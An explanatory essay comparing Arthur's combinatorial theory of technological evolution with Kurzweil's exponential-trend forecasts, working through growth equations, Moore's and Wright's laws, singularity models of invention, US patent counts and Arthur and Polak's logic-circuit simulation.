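# Technology as an Evolving System and Technology as an Exponential Trend

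## What the two accounts say

W. Brian Arthur and Ray Kurzweil both call technology an evolutionary process, but they mean different things by it, and their accounts yield different forecasts. Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, describes technology as a population of devices and methods that grows as existing ones are combined into new ones. Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on AI at Google, describes it through measures of performance, above all the amount of computation a dollar buys. In his account, these measures rise exponentially, and a forecaster can extend the trend to a future date.

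### Arthur: new technologies from existing ones

The novelist Samuel Butler was asking for a theory of machine evolution within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur describes the reasoning behind most later attempts at one. Many designers attack the same problem with different ideas, the designs that perform best survive, and the small differences between them add up until something new emerges. Arthur accepts this as a description of how an existing technology improves, such as the helicopter or the mobile phone, but denies that it explains where radically new technologies come from.

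Arthur's standard case is the jet engine. Engineers had refined the piston engine for decades, but no series of such refinements leads to a jet engine. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) contrasts this with a finch, whose beak can change in small steps until the bird belongs to a new species. Neither the jet engine nor the laser branched off from a predecessor in that way.

In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur points out that the jet engine could not have existed without compressors and gas turbines, or without machine tools precise enough to make them. He calls the general process combinatorial evolution, in which people construct new technologies out of existing ones, and some of the new ones then become components of later technologies. Most new technologies do their own job but never become components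 of others.

The theory also claims that a technology's components are themselves technologies. A compressor, for example, has a purpose and parts of its own. The theory's final claim is that every technology uses natural phenomena, usually several. *An -ology of technology*, a 2010 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of the jet engine, which uses Newton's third law, by which gas thrown backwards drives the engine forwards, and the Bernoulli effect, by which the pressure in a fluid drops as the fluid speeds up. *The Nature of Technology*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the book, accordingly defines a technology as an orchestration of phenomena for human use.

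Arthur needs the phenomena because combination alone cannot explain how the stock of parts grew beyond flint and obsidian. Rearranging Stone Age tools could not produce a magnetic resonance scanner. From time to time people discover a new effect, in this case nuclear magnetic resonance, and build a device that uses it, which then joins the stock. Capturing an effect also requires combining existing equipment. Engineers could use the reflection of radio waves off metal to build radar only because they already had transmitters, circuits and receivers.

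The triode shows how one building block can be used in many technologies. In the early 1900s the inventor Lee de Forest made it by adding a third electrode to a two-electrode vacuum tube, hoping to amplify weak radio signals. The tube did not amplify by itself, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with other circuit components to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement produced an oscillator, which generates radio waves of a single frequency and made modern transmitters and broadcasting possible. The triode could also act as a switch that a small voltage opens or closes. Switches wired together can carry out logical operations, and engineers built the early computers from these logic circuits. The sequence from de Forest's tube to the early computers took about four decades.

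Penicillin looks like a counterexample, since Alexander Fleming found its effect in a mould. Arthur replies that the effect became a treatment only through existing biochemical processes for isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. This reply works, but if methods of manufacture count as parent technologies, every technology has a great many of them, and Arthur concedes that picking out the important ones is partly a matter of taste. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology asks whether anyone seriously doubted that technologies come from earlier technologies, and what anyone can predict with the theory. The objection is partly right, because the bare statement is close to a truism. Two of Arthur's narrower claims are more substantial: that the accumulation of small variations does not produce new kinds of technology, and that complex technologies depend on simpler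 ones that were useful in their own right. He and his colleague Wolfgang Polak explored the second claim with simulated logic circuits.

Under this theory, if technologies had appeared in a different order, the ones built on them would have been different too. Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which builds itself up through the activity of small organisms; human inventors play the part of the organisms. Arthur adds that all future technologies will descend from present ones, though "we cannot say exactly how". Once a technology exists, it undergoes Darwinian variation and selection. The first jet engines, for example, were quite simple, while present ones have tens of thousands of parts.

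### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Kurzweil's account describes exponential growth, in which a quantity x grows at a constant percentage rate r. This means dx/dt = rx, and the solution is x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, which is about ten years when r is 7 per cent a year.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², with the solution x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(kx₀), so x goes to infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so any hyperbolic trend must break down before that date.

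Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling K: dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). While x is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when x is half of K, and then the curve flattens.

In the table all three curves start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
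|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20.00 | 3.42 |
| 20 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 40 | 16.00 | – | 7.40 |
| 60 | 64.00 | – | 9.35 |

With data from only the first doubling, a forecaster could hardly tell the curves apart, given ordinary measurement error. After twenty years, the exponential and logistic curves are still within about 10% of each other, but the hyperbolic curve has already passed the top of the chart. By year sixty, the exponential is almost seven times the logistic.

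Charts of such trends usually use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On this scale, an exponential is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time, a hyperbolic curve bends upwards, and a logistic curve levels off.

### Moore's observation

The best-known exponential trend in technology comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that adding components to a circuit makes each one cheaper, until so many circuits come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, but called the rate over the longer term somewhat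 less certain.

Ten years later the doubling had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, identified what had contributed to it. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called device and circuit cleverness, mainly using less of the chip's surface for insulation and wiring and more for working components. Moore did not expect the first two contributions to end soon, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which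 were less dense than memory chips.

Moore's law in its usual form, a doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years, dates from this revision. Writers also use the name more generally for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. How Moore arrived at the slower rate bears on the dispute between the two accounts. He found signs of a slowdown by examining the separate techniques that had produced the trend. The points from 1959 to 1975 lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extending that line would not have revealed a slowdown.

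### Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats Moore's law as one instance of an older, broader pattern. Under his law of accelerating returns, evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage's products speed up the next. Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, illustrates this feedback with computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design. He also describes an economic feedback, in which people spend more on computing as it becomes cheaper, and this spending raises the growth rate itself. He expresses both feedbacks in a short mathematical model.

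Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth ends within any single paradigm, just as rabbits that reach a new continent multiply only until food and space run out. A paradigm is his word for one method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. In the last phase investment moves to alternatives, and the successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The successor begins its own S-curve, and in Kurzweil's view the sequence of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He says the process as a whole draws on two resources, the growing power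 of its own tools and the variety of its surroundings, and he considers both relatively unbounded. In his view, the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain growth in this century.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the inflation-adjusted speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Randy Isaac of IBM had explained Moore's law as a set of expectations and goals within the chip industry. Kurzweil can answer that these cannot account for progress that began before chips existed.

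On a logarithmic scale, the 49 points bend upwards. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year around 2000. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he fitted to the data gives 0.00001 calculations per second per thousand dollars in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. Its doubling time shrinks from roughly four years to 1.2 over the century. A double exponential curve stays finite at every date, unlike a hyperbolic curve.

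In these earlier texts, Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology and held that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes from counting each decade at its final rate: ten years at double the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure a year of general progress the way they can measure calculations per second.

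Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, charts milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows the time before the present and the other the wait until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall near a straight line. The first wait was two billion years, while the wait between the personal computer and the Web was fourteen. To answer the criticism that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different compilers and found the same line. He takes it to show exponential growth, but the figures suggest hyperbolic growth, in which waits shrink in proportion to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Life is around four billion years old, and the personal computer was about thirty when the book appeared, so at both ends the wait is roughly half the time from the earlier milestone to the present. That would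 put the infinity at the present day. The axes also create part of the pattern, because the wait between two past milestones can't be longer than the time from the first one to the present. The chart is weak evidence about the future, and much weaker than the plot of computers.

The same book popularised Kurzweil's use of the word Singularity to mean a future period in which technological change is so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He explains the word with the hyperbola y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. But he writes that growth rates in his own forecast remain finite and only look vertical to an unaided human observer.

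By 2024 the claim had become narrower. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. His new plot covers the best programmable computers from 1939 to 2023, and he describes the result as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. A dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005. That is one doubling every sixteen months, the figure he gives himself, whereas in 2001 he had put the doubling time at a year and falling. The 2024 summary omits the upward bend that he stressed in the earlier essay.

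### Where the accounts conflict

Kurzweil's account is closer to Arthur's than readers might expect in one respect, because his succession of paradigms depends on technologies from outside the existing line of improvement. Smaller vacuum tubes did not lead to the transistor, just as better piston engines did not lead to the jet engine. Arthur's theory describes where such new technologies come from, which Kurzweil's law needs. Kurzweil's remark that each round of innovation uses the tools of the last also fits Arthur's account.

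Kurzweil and Arthur disagree about how technological evolution relates to biological evolution. Kurzweil regards it as a continuation of biological evolution under the same law, with human ingenuity and changing markets playing the role that mutation and changing environments play in nature. Arthur thinks living things evolve mainly through incremental variation and selection, and only rarely through combination, while new technologies originate mainly through combination. Little in either man's forecasts depends on this disagreement.

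A more important difference is that Arthur describes a population of technologies that do different things, while Kurzweil tracks a single quantity, which has to keep its meaning as the machines behind it change. Computation per dollar does this unusually well, because a census tabulator and a modern chip both perform calculations that can be counted. For the jet engine, one would have to choose among thrust, fuel consumption and reliability, and each would give a different curve. For penicillin or radar, it is hard to say which earlier technology should supply the first points. A plot of one quantity also leaves out changes of function. Kurzweil's plot shows the vacuum tube as a series of points between relays and transistors, but not that the tube came from radio and went on to serve both radio and computing.

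The two accounts support different kinds of prediction. Arthur's theory shows which technologies depend on others. Radar, for example, could not be built until radio existed. The theory also gives a sense of direction, since one can ask what could be built from a new technology. Kurzweil's method is meant to predict dates and levels of performance, which Arthur's theory does not. In 2001 he forecast that around 2023 a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second, and that around 2049 it would buy the capacity of all human brains. He places the Singularity at about 2045. The curve does not show which technology will do the calculating. Kurzweil named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm and carbon nanotubes as a promising way to build them, but these were his judgments about particular technologies,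 and the smoothness of the past trend does not support them.

Arthur and Kurzweil both give feedback a central role but draw opposite lessons from it. Before he turned to technology, Arthur was known for his work on increasing returns, in which a product gains further advantages the more people adopt it. Despite the similar name, this is different from Kurzweil's accelerating returns. In Arthur's models, feedback magnifies small chance events early on, and these decide which of several products takes the market, so nobody can predict the winner. In Kurzweil's model, feedback produces a regular curve, which he finds remarkable given the disorder of the invention and competition behind it. Both can be right if chance decides which technology wins but the field's total performance rises steadily regardless. That would require a successor to be ready each time a paradigm reaches its limits, as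 had happened four times in computing by 2001, by Kurzweil's count. Arthur's theory gives reasons to expect successors, since the stock of parts keeps growing, but no reason to expect them on schedule.

Arthur's theory allows for acceleration. Ten building blocks make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of combinations inventors could try grows much faster than the number of building blocks they have. Whether technology speeds up depends on how many of those combinations are useful and how quickly people can find them.

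## When combining technologies produces exponential growth

Several researchers have written equations for how fast a stock of knowledge or inventions grows. The type of growth depends mainly on how the number of new inventions each year changes with the number that already exist. If new inventions rise in proportion to the stock, growth is exponential. If they rise less than proportionally, growth is slower than exponential, and if they rise more than proportionally, the stock can reach infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, a narrower idea than Kurzweil's Singularity.

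### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil sets out his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It has two variables: V, the calculations per second that a unit of money buys, and W, the accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers. Two assumptions connect them:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

If computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), then V = c₁W. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and V grows at the same exponential rate.

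W grows exponentially because V is proportional to W. If V rose only with the square root of W, because each further piece of knowledge helped less than the one before, W would eventually grow with the square of time, and its doubling time would keep lengthening. If V rose with the square of W, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date.

Kurzweil assumes that computer power rises linearly with knowledge, and he calls this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit design and a faster algorithm each multiply a computer's speed by some factor. But if each unit of knowledge multiplies the pace at which knowledge grows by a constant C, the result is no longer exponential. The equation becomes dW/dt = C^W, where W is knowledge, and Kurzweil's solution goes to infinity at t = 1/ln C.

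W also has no independent measure. Without one, the first equation amounts to a definition of W, and the second reduces to the assumption that V grows in proportion to itself, which is the definition of exponential growth. The derivation describes a plausible feedback but gives no independent reason to expect an exponential. The growth rate c₁c₂ also has to come from the data.

Kurzweil gets the double exponential he saw in his plot of computers by adding spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge, W, now grows in proportion to N times V, and the solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. The second exponential therefore comes directly from the assumption about spending. If N instead rose in proportion to V, through the economic feedback Kurzweil describes, the equation would be dW/dt = cW², whose solution has a singularity.

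Kurzweil knows that any power of W above 1 has this effect. He rejects such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. He suggests a term proportional to W log W instead, by analogy with communication networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, estimated the value of a network with n users as n². Kurzweil considers n log n more reasonable because doubling the size of the Internet makes it more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. W log W grows faster than W but more slowly than any higher power of W, so knowledge stays finite at every date, whereas a W² term based on Metcalfe's rule would make it infinite by a finite date.

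### Inventions that combine in pairs

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, start from Arthur's claim about combination. They treat inventions like molecules in a chemical reaction, where two existing ones meet and may produce a third. If N is the number of inventions, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with N². Their general equation is

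dN/dt = μN^(1+z)

where μ sets the overall pace and z lies between 0 and 1. When z is 0, the equation gives exponential growth. When z is 1, every pair is equally likely to combine. For any z above 0, the solution is N(t) = [N₀^(−z) − zμt]^(−1/z). The expression in brackets falls to zero at

t = 1/(zμN₀^z)

and N becomes infinite.

A stock of 100 inventions, with z = 1 and μ = 0.0005 a year, initially grows by five inventions a year, or 5%. It follows the hyperbolic curve tabulated earlier, reaching 200 inventions in year 10 and the singularity in year 20. An exponential that starts at the same 5% reaches 165 in year 10 and 272 in year 20.

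Smaller values of z delay the singularity. The initial percentage growth rate is μN₀^z, so if growth starts at 5% a year, the singularity is 40 years away when z is 0.5 and 200 years away when z is 0.1.

Arthur says that most technologies never become components of others, which the simple model ignores. Including this would delay the singularity but not by itself prevent it. If only one invention in ten could serve as a component, there would be a hundredth as many useful pairs, and the singularity would come a hundred times later. Preventing it would require the share of technologies that can serve as components to shrink as the total number grows.

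### Old inventions losing relevance

Solé and colleagues model a shrinking share through ageing. They measure an invention's age by how many inventions have appeared since, and make its chance of use proportional to age^(−γ). With γ = 0, age has no effect, and a larger γ makes inventions obsolete faster. They also let each new invention combine k earlier ones instead of two.

For γ below 1, adding up these reduced chances over the whole stock gives an effective stock of N^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Each new invention draws on it k times, so

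dN/dt = [μ/(1−γ)^k] N^((1−γ)k)

The stock reaches a singularity if the exponent (1−γ)k is greater than 1, or equivalently if k > 1/(1−γ). If the exponent is exactly 1, the stock grows exponentially. If it is less than 1, the stock eventually grows as a power of time. For example, it grows as the square of time when the exponent is 0.5.

The table shows what this means for pairs (k = 2). Every row starts with 100 inventions and growth of 5% a year.

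| Ageing γ | Exponent (1−γ)k | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 156 | 225 | 400 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 163 | 259 | 619 | none |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 165 | 272 | 739 | none |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 167 | 287 | 931 | year 200 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 178 | 400 | – | year 40 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 200 | – | – | year 20 |

Exponential growth is the boundary between two much larger sets of cases. Nothing in the model moves k and γ towards that boundary, so combination alone is no particular reason to expect exponential growth. But curves near the boundary are as hard to tell apart at first as exponential and logistic curves are in their early stages. After twenty years, the values in the rows for exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 are both within 6% of the exponential.

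Solé and colleagues also try a harsher form of ageing, in which an invention's chance of use falls exponentially with age, as e^(−γ × age). The effective stock then cannot exceed 1/γ, however many inventions accumulate. For pairs, the equation becomes

dN/dt = (μ/γ²)(1 − e^(−γN))²

While N is small, this is close to μN², and the stock seems to be heading for a singularity. Once N is large, the term in brackets is close to 1 and inventions appear at a constant rate, so the stock grows linearly. In Solé and colleagues' illustration, 1/γ is 500,000 and the stock begins at 5,000. Extrapolating the early growth gives a singularity after 250 units of time, but the rate levels off at 200,000 new inventions per unit. They use the term "black hole" for the growing mass of inventions that are too old to combine with new ones.

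*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) presents a revised model that adds inventions with a single predecessor, such as an existing device applied in a new field. These inventions dominate at first, and growth is exponential. Later, inventions that combine two predecessors dominate and growth becomes faster than exponential, until ageing, if it is strong enough, makes growth linear. A period of exponential growth in the historical record would therefore be little help in predicting the next stage.

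The stock of usable parts keeps growing under power-law ageing, though more slowly than the total, but stops growing under exponential ageing. The model cannot show which kind of ageing is closer to the truth.

### The fit to US patents

In the 2014 version, Solé and colleagues fitted their hyperbolic curve to US patent data up to 2010. They tried a series of singularity dates and fitted the other two parameters for each. The best fit was for 2027, with the number of patents growing as (2027 − t)^(−0.87). That exponent corresponds to a z of about 1.14, which is close to the value for pure pairwise combination but outside the model's stated range of 0 to 1.

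In the text, the fit starts in 1980 and the margin of error on the 0.87 is 0.09, but in a figure caption the fit starts in 1950 and the margin is 0.06. Solé and colleagues also divide the whole record into three periods and estimate the exponent of N in each. They find about 1 for the industrial revolution, about 0.5 for the long period after it, and either 2.0 (in the text) or 3/2 (in a caption) for the most recent period. With either value, the exponent changed twice within the record, so it is risky to extend the latest value to a singularity. Solé and colleagues call the choice of period "far from simple", partly because changes at the patent office affect the counts.

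Patent counts since 2010 can test the fit. The US Patent and Trademark Office issued patent number 8,000,000 in August 2011, according to a list on the legal website JD Supra. With the fitted exponent and a singularity at the start of 2027, a curve through that point reaches about 18 million patents at the end of 2020 and more than 80 million at the end of 2025.

Official figures are far lower. FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a table in the St. Louis Fed's economic database, lists 219,614 grants in 2010 and 352,010 in 2020 for utility patents, the standard patents for inventions. Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, reports about 325,600 grants in 2024 and 325,800 in 2025, and describes a plateau since 2021. These grants bring the total to about 10.9 million at the end of 2020 and roughly 12.5 million at the end of 2025.

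The total grew by about 2.9% in 2011, 3.5% in 2019 and 2.7% in 2025. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage should have kept rising. The recent plateau looks more like the linear phase of the model with exponential ageing, but patents are an imperfect count of inventions, and the number granted depends partly on how the patent office works. The figures are much better evidence against the 2027 date than for any particular law of invention. The 2016 version omits both the fit and the date, and in it Solé and colleagues say they do not intend the model to reproduce the patent series.

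### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the new things that could arise next, given what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, begin with an equation for it that Koppl and colleagues had published a year earlier:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

Here M is the number of different goods or tools, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The factor αᵢ reflects how easily people find and test a useful combination of i items, and it gets smaller as i increases. The sum includes combinations of every size, from single items to all M. Ten items form 1,023 combinations, and twenty form more than a million.

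Steel and colleagues point out that the equation produces fractions of a tool, has no element of chance and never loses an item. They replace it with a random process, in which each set of i items produces a new item at rate αᵢ and each existing item disappears at a fixed rate. In the simplest case αᵢ = Pαⁱ, where P and α are constants. New items then arrive at the rate

λₙ = P[(1+α)ⁿ − 1]

when there are n items. This rate eventually outgrows any power of n, including the N² of the pairwise model. If nothing disappears, the average wait for the next item is 1/λₙ, and the waits shrink so fast that their sum is finite. The number of items therefore becomes infinite after a finite time.

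Steel and colleagues give an example that starts with 10 items, with α = 0.01 and P = 1. The average time to the explosion is about 242 units, with a standard deviation of about 12. By their formula, the first ten additions take 67 units on average, and reaching 100 items takes about 195 units from the start. Going from 100 to infinity takes only another 47. They see the same pattern in the history of tools, which grew from perhaps a dozen kinds 2.6 million years ago to several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons and billions today.

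Steel and colleagues prove that when items can also disappear, the process either dies out or explodes, unless only single items give rise to new ones. In that case it can grow exponentially, but it involves no combination.

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2017) gives another reason for a slow start: people can't make a product until they have all of its components. The study measures a component's usefulness by how many more products people can make with it than without it, and proves how the average changes as the stock of components grows. A larger stock raises average usefulness most for complex products. When the stock goes from 10 to 20 components, average usefulness rises almost fivefold for products with three components and about 92-fold for products with six.

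The explosion in the adjacent-possible model depends on the unrealistic assumption that inventors can, in effect, work on every combination at once. The factor αᵢ falls as combinations get larger, but not as the number of untried combinations rises. A hundred items form about 10³⁰ sets, and the model gives each set its own fixed chance of producing something.

### The capacity to develop ideas

In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), as Solé and colleagues summarise it, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that growth may be limited by how well people can turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. There are more possible combinations than there are people, time and money to develop them.

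Once the number of inventions people can develop each year limits growth, adding more possible pairs no longer speeds it up. A hundred inventions form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, but if people can develop only 50 inventions a year, the stock grows by at most 50 a year in both cases. If this capacity grows by 3% a year and remains the limiting factor, the stock will eventually grow by about 3% a year too.

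This is a sounder basis for exponential growth than the boundary case in the ageing model. It requires only that there are more promising combinations than people can develop and that the capacity to develop them grows at a constant percentage rate, whereas the boundary case requires k and γ to match. Capacity might grow at a constant rate because the economy does, or because new inventions make development easier, which is close to the feedback Kurzweil describes. But the second explanation again requires capacity to be strictly proportional to the stock of inventions. In either case, the growth rate comes from the capacity and depends little on the number of combinations.

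### Wright's law and the complexity of designs

The models so far count inventions, whereas the trends that forecasters extend usually track the cost or performance of one technology. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aircraft fell in a regular way as manufacturers gained experience. Under Wright's law, unit cost c is a power of cumulative production y, the total number of units made so far:

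c = c₀(y/y₀)^(−α)

Each doubling of y multiplies cost by 2^(−α). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, or an α of about 0.32. At that value, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

McNerney and colleagues explain the power law with a model of trial and error. A technology has n components, each with its own cost, and changing one component affects d components, including itself. At each attempt, the model picks a component and draws new random costs for all d components it affects. The new costs replace the old ones only if their total is lower.

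A single component shows why progress slows. If each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest cost found after t attempts averages 1/(1+t). This average reaches a tenth of the starting cost after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

Interdependence lengthens the wait. Suppose that every component has already come down to 0.1. A random draw improves a lone component one time in ten. For three linked components, the chance that the new total is lower is about 1 in 220, and for ten it is about 1 in 3.6 million. Over many attempts, McNerney and colleagues find that cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, with the exponent

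α = 1/(γd)

This γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and is unrelated to ageing. It equals 1 when all new costs are equally likely. The number of components n affects how long the decline takes to start but not its eventual rate.

When γ = 1, doubling the total number of attempts halves the cost if d = 1, cuts it by 21% if d = 3, and cuts it by 7% if d = 10. To halve the cost, engineers need 8 times as many total attempts when d = 3 and 1,024 times as many when d = 10.

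In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component's cost can fall when an attempt changes any group that includes it, so its rate of improvement depends on the smallest such group. The bottleneck is the component whose smallest group is largest. In one simulated design, a single bottleneck eventually made up most of the cost, which then fell in rare, large steps. In another, four components were equally slow, and the total cost fell steadily because their separate jumps averaged out. This averaging partly explains why disorderly invention produces smooth curves, which Kurzweil found remarkable.

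McNerney and colleagues model design as random trials, but they acknowledge that a real designer draws on science and past experience and should do better. Their model also keeps the links between components fixed, although engineers often improve a technology by rearranging those links. It therefore covers the refinement of an existing design, which Arthur also describes as variation and selection, but not the shift to a new one, such as from the piston engine to the jet engine.

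The formula is also hard to test. Analysts can estimate d from engineering diagrams of which parts affect which, but γ is difficult to measure separately. The typical 80% figure fits d = 3 with γ = 1, but it also fits any other pair whose product is 3. Researchers can't count attempts directly either, so they use substitutes such as cumulative production, research spending or time. If they use cumulative production, the model gives Wright's law.

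### From Wright's law to Moore's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, treat Wright's law and the general form of Moore's law as rival hypotheses. The second follows from the first whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Substituting y = y₀e^(gt) into Wright's law gives

c = c₀e^(−αgt)

so cost falls exponentially at the rate αg.

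With α = 0.32 and cumulative production growing by 20% a year, cost falls by about 5.7% a year and halves in about twelve years. If production grows by 40% a year, cost falls by about 10% a year. If annual output stops growing, cumulative production rises linearly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the decline in cost slows. While production grows at a constant percentage rate, both laws fit the data equally well. If that rate changes, cost keeps falling at the same exponential rate under Moore's law, but the rate of decline changes under Wright's law.

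In this account, exponential improvement therefore depends on experience growing exponentially. In the design model with γ = 1 and d = 3, halving a technology's cost every two years requires cumulative attempts to grow eightfold in that time, and those attempts need funding.

Falling costs can help by increasing demand. If prices follow costs and a 1% fall in price raises annual sales by ε%, Wright's law gives dy/dt = Ay^(αε), where A is a constant. This equation has the same form as the one for combining inventions, and it gives exponential growth only when αε = 1. With α = 0.32, a 1% fall in price would have to raise sales by about 3.1%. If buyers respond less strongly, growth in production slows, and so does the fall in cost, unless rising incomes, new uses or government purchases add to demand.

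## A computer experiment in which technologies evolve

The models of combination above count inventions without giving them functions. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated inventions that each have a definite function, so that a computer can check whether they are useful. Their technologies are logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. A circuit's truth table lists its outputs for every possible set of inputs, and so describes completely what it does. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that a computer can always work out what a combination of two circuits does, but could hardly judge whether papermaking combined with the Haber process for making ammonia would be useful.

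### How the program invents

The experiment begins with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NAND gates. Arthur and Polak also gave the program a fixed list of 87 needs, all common logical functions. The simplest is negation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Adding two eight-digit binary numbers is among the hardest.

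At each step the program picks 2 to 12 components at random and wires them together at random, without loops. Half of the picks come from the NAND gate and the circuits that already meet a need exactly. Nearly all the others come from the rest of the stored circuits, and a few are a constant 0 or 1. A constant can be useful because a NAND gate with one input held at 1 negates its other input. Negating the output of another NAND gate this way gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

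The program then compares the new circuit's truth table with the list of needs. It keeps a circuit that comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or that does the same job as an existing one with fewer or cheaper components. The new circuit replaces the one it improves on, even inside larger circuits, and becomes a component for later steps.

The program can keep circuits that are nearly correct. One of these, TECH-712, computed two of the three output digits of a 2-bit adder correctly, but not the lowest one. The program stored it and later added parts that corrected the error, producing a working 2-bit adder.

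### Adders and the steps towards them

Arthur and Polak ran the basic design for 250,000 steps, which took about 20 hours of computing time. The most complex circuits included a 4-bit adder and a circuit that checks whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, though not every run produced all of them.

When the experimenters cut the list to 13 needs that they considered useful for building adders, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. In his later account, Arthur says that several of the runs produced an 8-bit adder, but he does not mention the shorter list. The omission matters because, by choosing those 13 needs, the experimenters had already specified many of the intermediate steps.

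An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, so its truth table has 65,536 rows, each with 9 output digits. Each of those 589,824 digits could be 0 or 1, so there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions of this size. Only one of them is addition, and Arthur and Polak conclude that blind search would have had a negligible chance of finding it. But this count overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those functions are patternless tables that would need enormous circuits, whereas addition repeats the same simple operation for each digit.

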